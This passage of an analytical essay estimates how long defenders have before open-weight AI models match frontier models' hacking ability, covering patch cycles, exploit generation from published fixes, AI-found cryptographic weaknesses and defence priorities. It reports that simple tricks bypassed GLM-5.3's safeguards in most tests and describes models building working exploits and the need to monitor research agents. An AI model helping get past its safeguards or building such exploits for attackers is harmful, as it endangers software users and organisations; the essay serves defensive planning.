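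AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat a large jump like the one Claude Mythos Preview made in April. About four months later, in mid-August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai first limited access to selected security partners but later released the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, and reports that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests.

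Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with open-weight developers, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Their comparison is also loose. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but it was still behind the leading models. On this evidence, defenders had four to seven months before attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview.

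AI hacking ability also gets cheaper as it spreads. One long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

### A three-month repair cycle

Suppose an organisation needs two weeks to find a flaw, two weeks to fix it and two months to install the fix everywhere. The table shows how much time it has to spare, and how much it would have if the lag halved.

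| Diffusion lag | Time to spare | Time to spare if the lag halves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 1 month too late |
| 5.7 months | 2.7 months | About 5 days too late |
| 7 months | 4 months | 2 weeks |

Faster AI progress could halve the lag. If open-weight developers stay equally far behind in ability but everyone improves twice as fast, they cover that distance in half the time. The repair cycle then uses up the whole head start once progress speeds up by a factor of

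lag ÷ repair time = 5.7 ÷ 3 = 1.9

Better AI would also shorten the repair cycle. But even if finding and fixing flaws became instant, this organisation would still need two months to install the fixes, leaving it less than a month to spare if the lag halved.

The lag would grow instead if only the closed companies sped up. In six months at double speed, a closed company would make as much progress as it used to make in a year. An open-weight developer that started 5.7 months behind and kept to the old pace would need another 11.7 months to reach the same point. Anthropic's recent acceleration might therefore give defenders more time. But open-weight developers can also use AI in their research and learn from their competitors' products, so relying on that extra time would be risky.

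OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating on September 1, 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, they would reach similar hacking ability roughly between January and April 2027. An organisation that starts a three-month repair cycle in early December will finish in early March, about two months too late if those models arrive in January and a month early if they arrive in April.

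Some of an organisation's machines can also stay vulnerable long after its average repair time. Suppose finding and fixing a flaw takes a month, and half of the remaining machines then get the fix each month. If attackers lag by 5.7 months, about 4% of machines are still vulnerable when they catch up, compared with about 28% if the lag is half as long.

### Fixes that reveal flaws

A flaw that only the best closed model can find may become much easier to find once someone publishes the patch. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, so they don't need a model good enough to discover the flaw.

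Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser using fixes that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had published but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours for each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and it built a working attack on each. The fastest took 12 hours, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

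That price excludes more than $100,000 of preparation and experiments. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about as much. So a published fix doesn't always give attackers a way in, but defenders can't safely assume it won't.

For a flaw like these, the lag is about two days instead of several months. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that a typical Firefox fix took 19 days from publication to release, so a two-day lag leaves users exposed for about 17 days. Firefox is one of the better cases, because it updates itself and Mozilla now releases minor updates roughly every week. Large organisations typically take many weeks or months to patch their systems.

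Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to install, and testing them faster. Early-access programmes make this more urgent, because if defenders find thousands of flaws and publish the fixes, organisations that are slow to install them could be in more danger than before.

### What defenders did with early access

On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and began Project Glasswing, which gave trusted defenders early access to the model. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox with the model's help, according to foxxelabs' *Mozilla's 271-Vulnerability Fix*. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. In June it also made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more capable and less likely to refuse requests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*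 (2026).

The number of flaws found is a poor measure of how many have been eliminated. If each repair took an engineer two working days, 10,000 repairs would take about 90 years of one person's work, not counting the time to install them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. A software developer's post on jyn.dev, *a year to fix security*, also argues that the hard part left is getting the fixes installed.

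A British government trial shows the whole process on a smaller scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used leading models to search their public code. In a month they reported 407 findings. The models cost £13,000 to use, or about £32 per finding. Some findings would have let an outsider run programs on government systems. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings.

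This is a good result, but the conditions were favourable. The code was already public, so the teams could show it to an AI company without much extra review, and it had passed checks before publication. Older private systems will probably be harder. The teams also found that models flagged possible flaws much faster than people could check them. One team had several AI agents challenge each finding in turn, and a person still checked every line of the remaining findings.

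Defenders can also lose access to advanced models. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, including businesses and governments in allied countries. The government lifted the order after about three weeks, which is about an eighth of a 5.7-month head start.

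It is hard to tell how much the programmes helped. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls arguing in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", then strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert still largely holds the earlier view, but is now nervous about it.

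The original argument had a gap even before October. By the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview to repair flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before defenders had any head start, so the calm in September may partly reflect those repairs. It may also reflect that attackers had little need for new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that criminals were not using more zero-days, because years-old flaws still worked well enough.

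### Do attackers need the best models?

The formula may measure the wrong thing if good tools let a weak model perform as well as a strong one, because the head start would then depend on who has the tools. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre says AISI's own research shows that many models near the frontier are about equally good at searching code when people set them up well. In June the security company Aisle claimed that its AI tools had already beaten Mythos in several tests. Lawfare argues that freely available models are already very useful to attackers, and that the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries no longer expect to keep AI hacking capabilities from attackers.

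*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The researchers gave it tools that spotted suspicious patterns in code, supplied ready-made attacks and checked whether the program crashed. The whole system found all nine flaws they had planted. Without the hand-built parts, the model couldn't use any of the flaws to crash the program, though it pointed to the right line of code for two.

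But the tools in the experiment contained knowledge that skilled people had put there, so the result mostly shows that experts can build good tools, which was true before AI. Mythos Preview worried people because it needed much less expert help. A criminal gang with no experts gains little from a small model that needs an expert to make it work.

Other evidence is harder to rebut this way. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, a project in which a program redesigned the tools around an open-weight model. The resulting system found ten previously unknown flaws in a real web browser, two of them critical, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten. It ran on 192 AI chips for a week, or about 32,000 chip-hours, which is beyond most criminals but well within reach of a state or a large company.

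Tools also seem to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Spotting a mistake in code is only part of an attack, as Kimi K3's zero out of 41 illustrates, though better tools might have improved that score too. So defenders' head start is probably close to zero against well-resourced attackers who mainly need to find flaws, and closer to the measured lag against everyone else. Riegler and colleagues still consider it necessary for companies to restrict their models, but not sufficient.

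This also helps defenders. An organisation that can't get into Glasswing or Daybreak can start today with an open-weight model and good tools, and will probably find many of the same flaws.

### Two cases from cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates, and it is among the slowest parts of computing to replace. Two cases from 2026 show that the time defenders have to prepare depends heavily on whether an algorithm is already in use.

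HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. Its designers meant it to resist future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

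Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. Halving a hypothetical system's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the steps needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ to about 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Nobody had deployed it, so the installation time was zero and defenders still had almost the whole diffusion lag left. If HAWK had been adopted first, the same discovery would have forced vendors to rush to replace it in every product that used it. Testing new algorithms with the best available models before adopting them is therefore a defence that takes unusually little effort.

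The second discovery concerned algorithms already in use. On December 5, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

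Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid but saw no immediate threat, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Three days before the companies' statement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move.

In this case, installing the fixes takes up nearly all the repair time. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, starting from December 5, attackers could find the weaknesses themselves between April and July 2027. The actual date may be later, since the companies haven't released the models they used. The companies should therefore finish their own move roughly in time. An organisation that needs three years would be exposed for about two and a half years.

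The deadline may be earlier for secrets. If the weaknesses affect encryption, and not only signatures, an attacker can copy protected messages now and read them once a method is available. Defenders then also have to subtract the time a message must stay secret. If the lag is seven months and the move takes six, they have one month to spare for messages whose secrecy stops mattering immediately, but they are almost five years short for messages that must stay secret for five years.

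Withholding the methods probably gives defenders some extra time, though perhaps not much. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could too, especially now that it knows there is something to find. Secrecy also means organisations can't tell which systems to replace first. But they can respond without knowing the details, since the replacement standards already exist and many had planned to adopt them anyway. Adopting post-quantum cryptography early also reveals almost nothing to attackers, unlike a Firefox fix, which shows them where the flaw was.

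### What to finish before research speeds up further

The gap before automated AI research is best spent on defences that will take a long time even with excellent AI, because they depend on budgets, suppliers, physical equipment or people's habits. Searching for flaws is a worse use of that time, because it gets cheaper with each generation of models and defenders will have to repeat it each time anyway.

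| Defence | Why it can't wait |
|---|---|
| Faster installation of updates | Every later head start depends on it |
| Replacing systems that no longer get updates | AI can find their flaws, but nobody will send a fix |
| Moving to post-quantum cryptography | It can take years, and stored messages may already be at risk |
| Protecting model weights | A thief gets the newest model with no diffusion lag |
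| Isolating and monitoring research agents | Controls are harder to add once the company depends on the agents |
| Guaranteed access to defensive models | A government or company can withdraw access in days |

Installing updates faster should probably come first. If an organisation cuts its repair cycle from three months to one, AI progress would have to speed up 5.7 times, rather than 1.9 times, to use up its whole head start. Faster installation would be useful even if automated research never arrived, because it also helps against today's criminals. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that basic security failings still cause most successful break-ins, and that AI-run campaigns have exploited missing updates.

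Not every update can be automatic, because a bad one can itself shut down a business. Organisations that can't restart their machines at will, such as hospitals, need spare equipment or a way to cut a vulnerable machine off from the rest of the network until they can repair it. Buying and testing that equipment takes months, so there is good reason to order it before the next head start begins.

Protecting model weights also matters to people outside AI companies, because defenders lose their head start if someone steals a restricted model. If the gap is too short to finish both protecting weights and moving to new cryptography everywhere, companies will have to start with the most valuable models and the secrets that must stay private longest.

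Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI company protect their access to AI by negotiating guarantees, keeping open-weight models as a backup and sharing computing power with their neighbours. The backup would be several months behind the best model, but nobody could switch it off during an attack.

Better AI may soon write safer software and replace old systems at a fraction of today's cost, which is a reasonable argument for delaying an expensive rewrite of a program that works. But it is a poor reason to delay anything that takes years to install, because the same AI would also help attackers, and the old system would still be running when they got it.

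If the gap is as short as five months, even the cryptography will mostly be unfinished. Organisations could still turn on automatic updates, remove default passwords and disconnect machines that don't need to be online. AI companies could limit what their research agents can access. This takes weeks and is most useful before those agents take over the research.
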